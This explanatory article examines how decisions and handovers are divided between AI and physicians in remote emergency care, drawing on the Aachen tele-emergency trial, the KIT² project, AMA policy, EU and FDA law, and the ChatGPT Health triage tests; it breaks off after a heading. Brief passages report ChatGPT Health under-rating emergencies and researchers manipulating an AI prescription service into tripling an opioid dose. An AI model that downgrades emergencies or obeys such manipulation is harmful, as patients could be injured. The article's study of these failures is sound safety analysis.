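# Human oversight and handover between AI and human doctors in remote emergency care

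## What remote emergency care is and where AI enters it

Remote emergency care is the assessment and treatment of a possible emergency by someone who is not with the patient. Help may come by phone, text chat or video, or through a paramedic at the scene who takes instructions from a distant doctor. The oldest form is the emergency phone line, where a dispatcher (the person who answers the call and decides what help to send) has always had to judge patients without seeing them. A newer form relies on a tele-emergency physician, an emergency doctor who directs paramedics from a distance using live vital signs, a voice link and sometimes video. Most recently, AI has begun to transcribe calls, question patients, sort them by urgency and suggest diagnoses.

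### One patient, five stages

Suppose a 66-year-old woman in Aachen, a city in western Germany, wakes with pressure in her chest. *Telemedical support for prehospital Emergency Medical Service (TEMS trial)* (Stevanovic, Beckers and colleagues, 2017) describes how the city's telemedical emergency service works.

A woman dials the emergency number, and a specially trained paramedic in the dispatch centre answers. In the United States, too, a human answers the call, sets its priority and sends the crew. This model has hardly changed since the 1980s, according to Ramos in *Governing AI in emergency communications*. At this stage, AI mostly monitors the call. CISA (2025), the US government's cybersecurity agency, describes tools that transcribe calls live, pick out keywords that point to an emergency and send the call-taker written alerts. Some also translate. Seattle's fire department used AI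 to analyse medical calls for more than two years, according to EMS1's *Report finds Seattle 911 EMS calls monitored by AI without public disclosure* (2026). If the woman had opened a health service's chat instead, an AI might have asked her the first questions.

The next step is triage, the sorting of patients by how urgently they need care and where they should get it. The Aachen dispatcher works through a structured interview and then decides whether to send paramedics alone or paramedics and a physician. Chest pressure without collapse counts as severe but not immediately life-threatening. AI is also used in triage, though so far on non-emergency lines. Ramos mentions US pilots in which it handles non-emergency calls, assesses their urgency and routes them, and Roth (2026), in *Celebrating the Professionals Who Answer the Call*, saw such tools at work in Fairfax County, Virginia. Classifying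 a call as "non-emergency" is itself a triage decision, which the caller has often made by choosing which number to dial.

When the ambulance arrives, the paramedics examine the patient and record an ECG, the trace of the heart's electrical activity. They decide whether to call the tele-emergency physician, but standing instructions require them to do so before they give certain drugs or carry out invasive procedures. Once connected, the physician decides on the treatment. If the ECG shows the kind of heart attack in which an artery is usually fully blocked, the rules require a doctor to be with the patient in person. The next section covers what a German AI system for tele-emergency physicians may decide.

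The fourth stage is treatment on site. The paramedics place the intravenous line and give the drugs the physician orders. The physician watches the monitor until another doctor takes over. Many ECG machines use an old kind of AI to print an interpretation of the trace, which the paramedic and physician can overrule.

The last handover takes place at the hospital. The tele-emergency physician has phoned ahead with the woman's history, and a hospital doctor now takes responsibility for her. AI may help to read a scan or draft a note, while the hospital doctor decides on admission and treatment.

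### What reaches the remote physician

The Aachen system sends the physician live heart-rhythm curves, a twelve-lead ECG on request, blood pressure, oxygen saturation and the carbon dioxide level in the patient's breath. It also sends photographs and video, but Stevanovic and colleagues restrict their use. The physician may not diagnose from the images and must check aloud with the paramedics whatever the images seem to show.

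A remote physician cannot press on a patient's belly to feel whether the muscles tighten, feel that the skin is cold and damp, or smell alcohol or acetone on the breath. For a full examination, the physician depends on the paramedic to examine the patient and describe the findings. Results from the Aachen trial, described below, are consistent with this limitation, though they do not prove it. In the trial's remote arm, the remote physician had contact with 114 of 177 patients with a suspected acute coronary syndrome (a threatened or actual heart attack), but with 34 of 111 patients with an unexplained acute abdomen. The paramedics may have seen less use for a remote physician where the diagnosis depends on touch, or those patients may have needed only transport to hospital.

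The connection can also fail. Under Aachen's rule, nobody tries to repair the link while a patient is being treated, and the dispatch centre immediately sends a physician by road.

All this assumes a paramedic with a monitor. A doctor on an ordinary phone call has only the caller's voice and whatever the caller can describe. In a text chat, the doctor can't hear breathlessness and learns of it only if someone types it. An AI holding the same conversation has the same limited information.

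### Remote physicians against physicians on scene

The best evidence on how well remote care works when humans do all of it comes from Aachen, Germany. For severe emergencies, Germany sends a physician in a separate car that meets the ambulance at the scene. This can be slow, and doctors are in short supply. In 2012, the physician took more than 20 minutes to arrive in 17% of cases, according to Stevanovic and colleagues. Aachen had run a tele-emergency physician service alongside the cars since 2014. In *Telemedical support for prehospital emergency medical service in severe emergencies*, Kowark, Felzen and colleagues (2023) tested whether the city could send paramedics with the remote doctor on call instead of sending a doctor by car.

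Between August 2018 and September 2019, the dispatching software randomly assigned 3,531 patients to one arrangement or the other. The trial included only severe emergencies, such as suspected stroke or acute coronary syndrome. The researchers excluded cardiac arrest, respiratory failure, multiple injuries and other immediate threats to life because those patients may need a doctor to treat them in person. In the remote arm, paramedics went out without a doctor and could reach the tele-emergency physician by pressing a button.

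This was a non-inferiority trial, meaning it set out to show that the new arrangement was not worse than the old by more than a margin fixed in advance, here 1.5 percentage points. The primary outcome covered an allergic reaction, a fall in blood pressure that needed drugs to correct, respiratory insufficiency, and cardiac arrest within 24 hours. An event counted only if an independent committee, blind to the patient's group, suspected that the group assignment had caused it.

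The committee counted one such event among 1,544 patients in the remote arm and none among 1,676 in the on-scene arm. The trial met its criterion because the upper limit of the confidence interval for the difference was about 4.6 extra events per 1,000 patients under remote care, well below the margin of 15 per 1,000.

The test was easy to pass, though, because the margin of 1.5 percentage points was generous for a rate near zero. Kowark and colleagues had planned for a rate of 2% in the on-scene arm, for which that margin would have been reasonable. More patients also dropped out of the analysis in the remote arm (220, against 91), partly because more ambulance records were missing. The study also compared two services more than two doctors. Paramedics in the remote arm judged a physician unnecessary in 893 cases (58%), against 6% in the on-scene arm, where the doctor had often arrived before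 the paramedics could form a view.

In the single event, a patient had dangerously high blood pressure, the paramedics cancelled the remote physician's involvement, and nobody gave the treatment that the guidelines called for. Within 24 hours, the patient's heart stopped after a bleed inside the skull. No remote physician took up the case, so the event did not involve a remote physician's misjudgment.

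The secondary results depend heavily on whether a physician took part:

| Measure | On scene, all patients | Remote, all patients | On scene, physician involved | Remote, physician involved |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Patients | 1,676 | 1,544 | 1,568 | 651 |
| Completeness of medical history | 71.4% | 72.4% | 71.8% | 80.9% |
| Completeness of documentation | 74.0% | 66.4% | 75.8% | 84.5% |
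| ECG recorded | 80.1% | 68.7% | 82.7% | 93.6% |
| Intravenous line placed | 54.1% | 34.8% | 57.3% | 69.4% |
| Correct choice of hospital | 84.8% | 85.7% | 85.4% | 90.6% |

Remote physicians did better than physicians on scene on every one of these measures and spent less time on each case (16.5 minutes against 28.2). Kowark and colleagues credit the software, which displays the relevant guideline and checklist. That is plausible, but there are other explanations. The remote physicians were board-certified anaesthetists who had completed at least 500 missions, while a doctor on scene could be in the fourth year of residency. The remote physicians also saw only the patients whom paramedics chose to refer. Across all patients, where randomisation still protects against this selection, the remote arm had fewer ECGs and poorer records. Deaths within 24 hours were similar (10 of 901 patients with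 follow-up in the remote arm, 8 of 993 in the other), but the trial was far too small to support conclusions about deaths.

Its outcomes also did not include whether the physician made the correct diagnosis. A retrospective study from 2020, which Kowark and colleagues list among the earlier non-randomised work, compared the diagnostic concordance of remote and on-scene physicians. Without random assignment, a difference in the patients each group sees can be mistaken for a difference in skill.

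### How far AI has come in the call centres

No trial like the one in Aachen has tested AI across a whole emergency service, but there are surveys of who has bought or tried it. Carey reported in *Survey* (December 2026) that 42% of US emergency call centres were using, piloting or evaluating AI. The 740 respondents wanted it to start with routine work (call transcription, non-emergency calls, translation) and broadly agreed that it would never replace human staff.

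The 42% is a share of individual professionals rather than of centres, so a large centre may be counted several times. "Evaluating" can mean a sales meeting. The centres also send police and fire crews, which makes the figure a poor guide to medical triage. A day later, SecurityInfoWatch's *Survey Finds Two-Thirds of 911 Centers Are Using or Exploring AI* (2026) reported a higher figure from what appears to be the same research. It names its sources as APCO International, a professional association for emergency communications, and RapidSOS, a company that sells technology to these centres. The two-thirds figure is probably higher because it includes "exploring" AI.

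An earlier survey gives a better idea of how adopters use the tools. The breakdown in Built In's *What the Future of Human-AI Collaboration Looks Like for Emergency Response* seems to come from the 2025 *Pulse of 9-1-1* report, which surveyed 1,379 public safety professionals, according to Police1. Among those who had adopted AI, one in four used live transcription and 19% used translation. Only 10% were piloting automated triage or virtual assistants. Yet 49% named automated triage when asked what would most lighten the workload, so there is demand for AI to go beyond taking notes and sort patients.

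### How to measure triage

Sorting can go wrong in two directions. Under-triage means rating a patient as less urgent than the patient is, and over-triage means the reverse. Suppose that 1,000 people contact a service and 50 of them have a true emergency:

| | Rated urgent | Rated not urgent |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 50 true emergencies | 45 | 5 |
| 950 other patients | 190 | 760 |

Sensitivity is the share of true emergencies that the service rates as urgent, here 45 of 50, or 90%. The service under-triages the other five patients. Specificity is the share of the remaining patients whom it rates as not urgent, here 760 of 950, or 80%. It over-triages the other 190, who outnumber the emergencies it finds by about four to one because true emergencies are rare.

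A more cautious service might catch 49 of the 50 emergencies but also rate 380 of the others as urgent. It would find four more emergencies but send 190 more unneeded responses. No algorithm can determine whether that is worthwhile, which depends on how many ambulances and doctors there are.

Overall accuracy is nearly useless here because a service that rated everybody as not urgent would be right 95% of the time and miss every emergency. The five missed patients are 10% of the emergencies but 0.5% of all contacts, and a vendor may prefer to report the second figure.

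Someone also has to check whether triage decisions were right. Under-triage is often missed because a patient whom the service sends home may never appear in its records again, while over-triage shows up in every shift report. In the Aachen trial, paramedics thought a physician was unnecessary for 58% of the patients in the remote arm, although all the patients in that arm had symptoms that called for one under the dispatch criteria. If the paramedics were right, the criteria over-triaged most of these patients. But they were wrong about at least one, the patient with the dangerous blood pressure, and Kowark and colleagues found that error because they were checking for such errors in a trial.

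If an AI is used at any of the five stages of the woman's case, a designer has to settle who decides, such as whether the software may rate her chest pressure as harmless or only suggest that rating. The designer also has to settle how the case passes between the AI and a doctor, including how the doctor is alerted. Someone must also decide what to tell her about whether a person or an AI is asking the questions.

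## Which decisions stay with the physician

Nobody can settle who decides for a whole service at once, because the same software may be fit to find the nearest suitable hospital and unfit to tell a patient to stay at home. A designer has to list the decisions along the pathway and assign each one. For a service like Aachen's, with a phone line or chat in front of it, the list looks roughly like this:

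| Stage | Decision | The error that is harder to repair |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First contact | Whether to treat the contact as an emergency | Treating an emergency as routine |
| First contact | What to send, and how fast | Sending too little or too late |
| First contact | What the caller should do meanwhile | Not starting chest compressions |
| Triage | Whether the patient can stay at home | Keeping a seriously ill patient at home |
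| Scene | Whether to involve the remote physician | Leaving the physician out |
| Scene | What the patient probably has | Settling early on a harmless cause |
| Treatment | Whether to give a drug or carry out a procedure | Depends on the drug or procedure |
| Treatment | Whether to end resuscitation | Ending it too soon |
| Transport | Whether to take the patient to hospital | Leaving the patient behind |
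| Transport | Which hospital | Choosing one that lacks the treatment |
| Hospital | Whether to admit or discharge | Discharging an unstable patient |

Dispatchers and paramedics make some of these decisions today. Dispatchers send ambulances, and Aachen's paramedics usually choose whether to call the tele-emergency physician. Physicians influence these two decisions only through rules they wrote in advance, so the designer has to ask whether an AI may replace the dispatcher's or paramedic's judgment as well as the physician's.

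### Five questions for each decision

- Can an error be undone in time? Add the time until somebody notices the error to the time it takes to correct it, and compare the sum with the time until the harm becomes permanent. A dispatcher can recall an unneeded ambulance. A stroke that everyone takes for a migraine may pass the point of no return before anybody looks again.
- Does the decision need information only a person can get? Examples are anything that takes touch or smell, or the sight of a relative who answers every question for the patient. A paramedic can supply much of this, but on a text chat nobody can.
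- Can a physician check the AI's reasons in the time available? Reading a recommendation is not checking it. The physician has to see which findings it rests on and compare them with the patient. If that takes two minutes and the decision has to fall in thirty seconds, the approval is a formality.
- Does the decision turn on the patient's values? Two patients with identical findings may reasonably want different things.
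- What happens if no physician is free? The answer has to name something concrete, such as a wait of known length, a nurse, a paramedic's standing instructions, or no care at all.

An AI may act alone if errors can be undone, it already has the information the decision needs, and the decision does not depend on the patient's values. Otherwise, a human decides and the AI may at most make a suggestion. If the physician has no time to check a suggestion, the software should withhold it until the physician has formed a view, or not show it at all. If no physician is available, the fallback should normally err towards more care, and a borderline decision may go to the AI if the alternative is no care. No trial has tested this procedure, and its main use is to make designers write down the reason for each assignment.

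Whether a decision stays with the physician often depends on its direction, so the list of decisions should include "rate the patient" twice, once for raising the urgency and once for lowering it.

### Why an AI may raise urgency more safely than lower it

Take again the 1,000 people of whom 50 have a true emergency. Suppose that a dispatcher and an AI each catch 90% of the emergencies and correctly clear 80% of the others, and that their mistakes are independent. The result then depends on which way the AI may change the dispatcher's rating:

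| Arrangement | Emergencies missed (of 50) | Other patients rated urgent (of 950) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Dispatcher alone | 5 | 190 |
| AI may raise the rating but not lower it | 0.5 | 342 |
| AI may lower the rating but not raise it | 9.5 | 38 |

If the physician and the AI each miss 10% of emergencies, independently of each other, the service's miss rate depends on what the AI is allowed to change. If the AI can only raise the urgency level, the service misses an emergency only when both miss it, which happens in 1% of cases. If the AI can only lower the level, both have to recognise the emergency. They do so in 81% of cases, so the service misses 19%.

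The dispatcher and the AI probably don't make fully independent errors, because both hear the same caller, and a caller who plays down her pain misleads both. If they missed exactly the same emergencies, the AI would find none of the five that the dispatcher misses. But whatever the overlap, an AI that can only raise the rating cannot make the system miss an emergency that the dispatcher has caught, as long as the dispatcher keeps rating as carefully as before. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, could make the dispatcher less careful.

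The asymmetry also holds when the AI speaks to the patient first, without a dispatcher's rating. If it wrongly rates a case as urgent, the human who takes over can find the mistake within minutes, but nobody reviews the case after the AI rates a condition as harmless and closes the contact.

However, raising urgency also increases false alarms. In the example, the service responds urgently to 152 more people to find 4.5 more emergencies, or about 34 extra responses for each emergency. An ambulance on a false alarm can't go to another patient, so in a service near its capacity, over-triaging one patient would under-triage another. The AI can instead move the case to the top of a dispatcher's queue, which takes a minute of the dispatcher's attention rather than a vehicle and a crew.

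### The test on five decisions

A dispatcher can call back an ambulance that turns out not to be needed, but nobody can recover the time lost by sending one late. An AI has largely the same information as the dispatcher, because it comes from the caller. There is no time for a physician to check. The patient's values seldom matter, though someone dying at home under palliative care may not want the ambulance that a frightened relative has requested. If all the dispatchers are busy, the caller waits. An AI may therefore alert the dispatcher, move the call up the queue and, if nobody answers, send an ambulance that a dispatcher can cancel. It should not refuse an ambulance or downgrade the response on its own.

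The AI may collect the history and propose that a patient stay at home, but a clinician should decide, because wrong advice to stay at home is hard to correct. The error comes to light only if the patient gets in touch again, and a patient who has just been reassured has a reason not to. The advice may also depend on an examination that nobody has done, or on the patient's values. An 85-year-old may prefer some risk in her own bed to a night on a hospital trolley, but somebody has to make sure that she understands the risk. A patient who can safely stay at home can also wait a quarter of an hour for a nurse or physician to confirm the advice. When no clinician is free, the service should keep the case open, offer care in person, and tell the patient which symptoms mean that she must call the emergency number at once.

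Whether a drug's effects can be reversed depends on the drug. A paramedic can turn off oxygen, and an antidote can reverse an opioid, but nobody can undo bleeding in the brain caused by a clot-dissolving drug. The paramedic can supply the patient's weight, allergies and current medicines, and a physician can check a suggested dose quickly if the software shows the findings and the guideline behind it. If no physician is free, the paramedic follows standing instructions that physicians wrote without time pressure. An AI should therefore not order a drug, but it may warn of an allergy or an interaction. It should not, however, be able to block the drug. Erring on the side of caution is safe when judging urgency but not when deciding treatment, because withholding adrenaline in a severe allergic reaction can be as deadly as giving the wrong injection.

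Of the five decisions, choosing a hospital suits an AI best. The choice depends on distances, free beds and which departments are open, which a computer can track better than a physician can. The physician or paramedic can check the proposal quickly. A human should confirm it because an error wastes time, sometimes a lot if a second ambulance has to move the patient later. The patient may also want a hospital where the staff know her, or one her husband can reach. If no physician is free, the paramedics can take the AI's proposal and compare it with their usual rule for that kind of case.

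Ending resuscitation fails nearly every part of the test. Stopping by mistake cannot be undone. The decision needs facts from people in the room, such as when the patient collapsed, whether anyone began compressions and whether the patient left written wishes. It also depends on values, because a patient may have refused resuscitation beforehand, in which case continuing would also wrong them. A physician can check a few recorded facts quickly, but still needs to weigh them with the crew and the family. The software may keep time and display the heart rhythm. If the paramedics cannot reach the physician, they continue resuscitation unless a valid refusal or their standing instructions require them to stop. The Aachen trial does not provide evidence on this decision because Kowark and colleagues excluded patients in cardiac arrest.

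### The German KIT² project

German researchers are developing an AI for the middle of this pathway, when a tele-emergency physician is already on the line. The federal research ministry funds the project, called KIT² (*KI-unterstützter Telenotarzt*, or AI-supported tele-emergency physician). *Artificial Intelligence in Prehospital Tele-Emergency Medicine* (Durdova, Schmidt and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that is meant to suggest preliminary diagnoses, drugs and other interventions, and the most suitable hospital, given the patient's needs and the resources available. The physician enters findings such as blood pressure, temperature, medicines and allergies, and still makes every decision and is responsible for it.

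This is a defensible role for an AI under the five-question test. It proposes drugs and hospitals but does not send ambulances or keep patients at home. The physician types in the findings, and so has looked at each one before the suggestion appears, but the software can't catch a finding the physician has overlooked.

*AI support in prehospital telemedicine* (Durdova, Groß and colleagues, 2026) reports that tele-emergency physicians in Germany now handle parallel missions, calls from outside their own region and a growing number of patients. This workload is the reason for building the system, but if the service uses the time the AI saves to give each physician more simultaneous patients, the physician has less time to check each suggestion. A designer who relies on that check should set the number of parallel cases before the service starts using the software.

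That study's researchers interviewed 11 tele-emergency physicians about what they would require of the system, what worried them and whether they would work with it. The physicians had some fears but were generally positive, and thought a well-designed system could reduce their workload and improve care. The interviews can show what kinds of concern physicians have, but 11 is too few to tell how common each one is.

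In the larger public survey, 570 people answered an online questionnaire between August and December 2023. Durdova and colleagues removed one minor, the fastest 10% of respondents and 15 statistical outliers, which left 497. Participants read a short description of the system and rated twelve favourable statements about it from 1 (strongly disagree) to 4 (strongly agree).

Mean acceptance was 2.90 (standard deviation 0.60), which is 0.4 above the midpoint of the scale. Durdova and colleagues call this moderate. Men scored higher than women (3.02 against 2.82), but the difference was no longer significant after adjusting for age and everyday use of AI. People who had been through emergency care, as patients or companions, scored almost the same as people who had not (2.89 against 2.87). People who used chatbots or route suggestions more often were more accepting.

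Several things suggest that the mean acceptance score of 2.90 is an upper estimate. It rests on only 312 of the 497 participants. The analysis excluded 15 outliers on the acceptance scale, and with a mean of 2.90 and a maximum of 4, these were almost certainly very low scores. The exclusion therefore probably removed the most hostile respondents, and restoring 15 scores from the bottom of the scale would lower the mean to about 2.8. The participants came from institutional websites, social media, a popular science magazine's website, a patient organisation's mailing list and flyers. About 59% had a university degree, and only two had no more than the basic school certificate. They were also judging a paragraph of text in 2023, and were not in distress.

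In written answers from 392 people, participants consistently wanted the physician to make the final decisions. The description they were given had already said that the physician would, which weakens this evidence. Some of their worries are more informative because they were unprompted. Participants feared that physicians might follow the AI to protect themselves legally, and might have to justify themselves whenever they departed from it. If so, physicians would lose some control over decisions that were still formally theirs. Durdova and colleagues also cite earlier research in which people accepted AI as a help with diagnosis and treatment but rejected it for triage, so a service that automated triage first would be starting with the use the public is least willing to accept.

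### A framework for AI that talks to patients

KIT² addresses a physician. An AI that questions patients directly needs stricter limits, because no clinician stands between its output and the person acting on it. Rehman, Jarrett and colleagues (2026), in *An Evidence-Based Framework for Patient-Facing Artificial Intelligence Integration in the Emergency Department*, propose such limits for hospitals. Under their framework an AI must not decide any of the following on its own:

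- the emergency triage level
- the final diagnosis
- the definitive treatment plan
- the discharge of a patient who may be unstable

The AI may ask the patient why she has come, what worries her most and what she hopes for, and turn her answers into a structured record. A licensed triage nurse then assigns the urgency level, and staff verify any field in the record that could imply one. The AI's questions must not delay the nurse's triage or emergency treatment, so the AI asks for the extra history only after the minimum safety checks.

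Oversight also changes between phases of the visit. At discharge, a clinician approves every text before the patient sees it. Rehman and colleagues justify this by noting that up to 18% of discharge materials from earlier language models contained potentially harmful inaccuracies. After discharge, each automated check-in needs a named person who will act on the reply.

Emergency physicians can't read everything such a system writes. Rehman and colleagues would have nurses or quality coordinators review low-risk output, while physicians settle conflicting recommendations and high-risk ones, which include anything affecting the triage level. Medical directors would audit the system periodically. Each hospital would also document a "kill switch" procedure that sets out who may turn the AI off across the organisation, what triggers this and how staff work while it is off.

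The framework is a proposal that no trial has tested. It also assumes a hospital, where the triage nurse is close enough to see the patient. A chat service has no such nurse, so a designer who borrows the framework has to connect patients to a clinician or accept that the main safeguard is missing. The framework is stricter than the five-question test in one respect, because it does not let the AI raise or lower the triage level. The difference is smaller in practice. Rehman and colleagues want any high-risk change in symptoms to bring a nurse immediately rather than automated reassurance, so the AI can in effect escalate a case but not downgrade it.

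### Physician authority and patients without a physician

The dispute behind these allocations is about whether physicians should have the last word at all. The American Medical Association (AMA), the main professional body for US doctors, holds that they should. Its June 2026 policies, announced after its annual meeting, treat AI as an assistive tool and not an autonomous decision-maker. In November it publicised a further policy that AI cannot hold a physician's licence.

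The AMA's *The Physician's Role in the Digital and AI Era of Medicine* (2026) gives the fullest reasons for leaving these decisions with physicians. It describes clinical judgment as balancing competing risks, fitting the decision to one patient's circumstances and goals, and being accountable for it. This argument does not depend on physicians diagnosing better than machines. For example, a patient with a possible heart attack may take blood thinners and have bled before. Treatment would lower the danger from the heart attack but raise the risk of bleeding. Even a perfect estimate of both risks would not settle which one she should accept, so someone has to make that choice with her and be accountable for it.

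The AMA also argues that physicians will be able to oversee an AI in the future only if they keep the skill to do the work without it, which requires practice. This skill matters particularly in remote care, where connections fail and a human may have to take over in the middle of a case.

John Whyte, the AMA's chief executive, suggested to the news site Axios that no one with chest pain would want a language model to treat them in the emergency room. *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI* (Owens, 2026) reports his comment alongside an opposing opinion piece in the medical journal *JAMA* by Ezekiel Emanuel, a former White House health adviser, and his co-authors. They argue that generative AI rivals or outperforms doctors at tasks such as taking a history, diagnosing and prescribing. They expect autonomous AI to be ready for some, maybe many, medical workflows by 2030, and they think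 that keeping a human in the loop may make results worse. If they are right about this, requiring a physician's approval could make care less safe. TechTarget's *AMA, DiMe launch AI framework for physicians amid rapid tech progress* notes that the co-authors include the head of Curai Health and the founder of Khosla Ventures. The AMA also has an interest, because it represents physicians, whose work is at stake.

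In posing the question, Whyte assumes that the emergency room has a doctor. Writing in the Los Angeles Times in 2026, the emergency physician Hashem Zikry describes patients who go without care: people who run out of an essential medicine and can't get a refill, a diabetic who has not seen his specialist for months, and a patient whose untreated urinary infection became a kidney infection. He argues that cost and shortages leave most Americans choosing "between AI and nothing" rather than between AI and a trusted family doctor. By his figures, one in three Americans already uses chatbots to diagnose symptoms and direct their care, twice as many as a year earlier.

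This argument is strong because it takes into account the patients who give up waiting for a physician. A rule that reserves a decision for physicians protects the patients who reach one, but it does nothing for those who give up, and error counts leave out the harm to them. Some of them will later call an ambulance for a condition that a prescription would have cured. Zikry also wants safeguards, including independent evidence and security testing before a system opens, a national minimum standard, and a route to accountability when a system harms someone. He discloses that he has joined Counsel Health, a company that uses AI to widen access to care.

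In remote emergency care, the dispute is largely about what happens when no physician is free. Someone who calls an emergency number can get help without an AI, because a dispatcher can send a crew. In that setting, the access argument supports an AI that answers when the lines are full and calls for help, but gives little support to one that turns callers away. The argument is stronger for a night-time advice line with a four-hour wait, since some callers will stop waiting and decide for themselves. Zikry's own examples are mostly refills and minor infections, for which an AI is easiest to defend.

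Utah is trying such a case in a pilot that lets an AI renew prescriptions. The parties to the pilot, according to an AMA resolution, are Doctronic, a Utah technology company, and the state's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy. Renewal does well on the five questions: a clinician has already chosen the drug, the relevant history is mostly on record, there is usually time to correct an error, and a patient who can't reach a doctor may run out of medicine. None of this holds for a new drug in an ambulance. Henry's *With AI increasingly part of care, transparency and quality are musts* quotes Whyte's objection to the pilot in *The Salt Lake Tribune*, which was that patients must be able to trust that such systems are safe and subject to meaningful oversight. Zikry himself reports that researchers manipulated an AI prescription service into tripling an opioid dose. An AI authorised to renew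 a prescription should therefore not be authorised to change it, and the software should enforce that limit whatever the patient types.

The AMA has since moved closer to using evidence to decide what AI may do. Its framework of 13 October 2026 for AI that performs clinical functions starts from the principle that "clinical authority should be earned through evidence", according to Kallur in *American Medical Association Releases AI Governance Framework*. A provider should define what the AI does, what evidence supports it, what it may do under which oversight, and who is accountable. The AI's authority can then change as evidence, performance or risk changes. The framework is not binding, and it is hard to reconcile with the June policy that AI should never decide autonomously. If followed, it would let an AI lower a triage rating once it had shown on enough real patients that it does so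 safely.

### What the law already fixes

Point 5(d) of Annex III to the EU AI Act (Regulation 2024/1689) classifies AI as high-risk if it is intended to evaluate and classify emergency calls, to dispatch emergency services or set their priority, or to triage patients in emergency healthcare. Article 6(3) exempts tools that pose no significant risk, for example because they perform only a narrow procedural task. Software that only transcribes calls might qualify for this exemption, but software that ranks callers by urgency is much less likely to.

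Under Article 14, the provider must design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The overseers must be able to:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it malfunctions
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse the output
- intervene or stop the system

Article 26 requires the organisation that uses the system to assign human oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. A dispatcher who can see the AI's rating but needs a supervisor's permission to change it would hardly have the necessary authority.

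Neither article reserves a decision for a physician or requires a human to approve each triage rating. For remote biometric identification, such as picking out a face in a crowd, Article 14 generally requires two people to confirm a match before anyone acts on it. The legislators wrote no similar rule for emergency triage, so European law secures the power to override the AI but lets the service decide how to divide decisions between the AI and physicians.

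These duties were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them when it entered into force on 27 July (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, The National Law Review, 2026). They now start on 2 December 2027 for the tasks listed in Annex III, which include emergency triage, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already covers. Software that suggests diagnoses or drugs may fall under the later date as a medical device.

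In the United States, Section 520(o)(1)(E) of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act exempts some decision-support software from regulation as a medical device. One condition is that clinicians can independently review the basis of a recommendation, so that they do not have to rely primarily on it. The exemption does not cover software that analyses medical images or signals such as an ECG.

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) updated its guidance on this exemption in January 2026 and loosened its oversight of tools that assist doctors. Zikry, describing the guidance in the Los Angeles Times, gives a program that warns a doctor of a drug interaction before she signs a prescription as a clear example of an exempt tool. He finds no comparable exemption for AI that talks to patients without a doctor, or for recommendations in time-critical situations, and concludes that both presumably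 remain under full FDA oversight.

That reading follows from the statute, since a physician who has no time to review the reasons has to rely on the recommendation. The same suggestion can therefore be exempt or not, depending on how much time the physician has to review it. Advice on which blood-pressure tablet to prescribe next week may be exempt, while advice on which drug a paramedic should inject now probably is not. A vendor who describes an emergency product as only decision support should be able to show how long a physician needs to check one suggestion and how long the emergency allows.

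## When the AI must hand over to a human

An AI that may raise a patient's urgency but not lower it needs rules for when to call somebody. Escalation is the AI's decision that a human must take up the case. Handover is the transfer that follows, of the patient's information and of responsibility for the patient. Eight things can trigger an escalation:

- a red flag, meaning a symptom or finding that calls for urgent action whatever the other findings
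- the model's own uncertainty
- disagreement between two models
- a request from the patient
- signs of distress or confusion
- no answer from the patient
- elapsed time
- a technical failure

A service could let the model decide when to send people to emergency care, without separate triggers. Consumer chatbots already work this way, and several studies from 2026 measured how often those decisions are wrong.

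### The ChatGPT Health test

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a version of its chatbot for health questions, in January 2026. In February, researchers at the Icahn School of Medicine at Mount Sinai in New York published the first independent safety test of it in *Nature Medicine*. Mount Sinai's *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* (2026) describes the design. The team wrote 60 scenarios across 21 specialties, and three physicians set the correct urgency for each, using guidelines from 56 medical societies. The team then ran every scenario under 16 conditions, for a total of 960 exchanges. The conditions varied the patient's race and gender, added somebody who played down the symptoms, or left the patient without insurance or transport.

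ChatGPT Health under-triaged 52% of the emergencies, according to Digital Health's *ChatGPT Health fails to flag over 50% of medical emergencies* (2026). It did well on strokes and severe allergic reactions, but for impending respiratory failure and diabetic ketoacidosis (a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood when insulin runs short), it recommended seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours.

The 52% is based on very few cases. Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, went through the released data and found only four scenarios in which immediate emergency care was the sole acceptable answer. These were an asthma attack and a case of ketoacidosis, each presented once with measurements and once with symptoms alone. Each scenario was tested under 16 conditions, giving 64 answers. Of these, 33 (52%) were not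 urgent enough, and 28 of those 33 concerned asthma. The test is good evidence that ChatGPT Health under-rated the urgency of this asthma attack, but weak evidence about emergencies in general.

### Whether multiple-choice answers caused the failures

The Mount Sinai researchers also required ChatGPT Health to pick one of four letters, use only the information in the message, state its confidence and ask no questions. Fraile Navarro and colleagues suspected that these rules caused some of the failures, and tested other models with and without them.

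The researchers ran each model 25 times per format on an asthma case of their own. When required to answer with a letter, GPT-5.2 chose emergency care 4 times, Gemini 3 Flash 6 times and Gemini 3.1 Pro never. In free text, all three recommended it in all 25 runs. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.6 answered correctly every time in both formats.

Then they ran the 60 original scenarios on six models (GPT-5.3 Instant, GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro), and the effect reversed. These are the results for the four emergencies:

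| Wording of the case | Form of the answer | Under-triage |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Original | Letter, under the exam rules | 17% |
| Original | Free text | 35% |
| Rewritten as a patient might put it | Free text | 50% |
| Rewritten as a patient might put it | Letter | 21% |

Fraile Navarro and colleagues therefore withdrew a claim from an earlier version of their paper that natural conversation corrects poor triage. They still hold that the measured rate depends heavily on the format, and the table supports this. But the table can't show how much of the difference comes from the advice and how much from the scoring, because two language models had to convert each free-text answer into a letter.

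Most of the free-text misses were answers that made the decision to escalate depend on something the patient had yet to check or report. For ketoacidosis without measurements, the models typically told the patient to check her glucose and ketones now, get seen today, and go to the emergency department if the readings were high or she couldn't take them. The scoring counted this as too low. Across all 60 scenarios, 60% of the free-text answers were conditional in this way.

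That is a reasonable way to start a conversation, and a physician who reviewed two such answers judged them safe. In a remote emergency service, such an answer is safe only if somebody waits for the reading, because the patient may have no test strips or may fall asleep. The software therefore has to ask about every "if" in its advice, set a deadline for the answer, and escalate if the answer is bad or doesn't come in time.

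### Emergencies downgraded to same-day care

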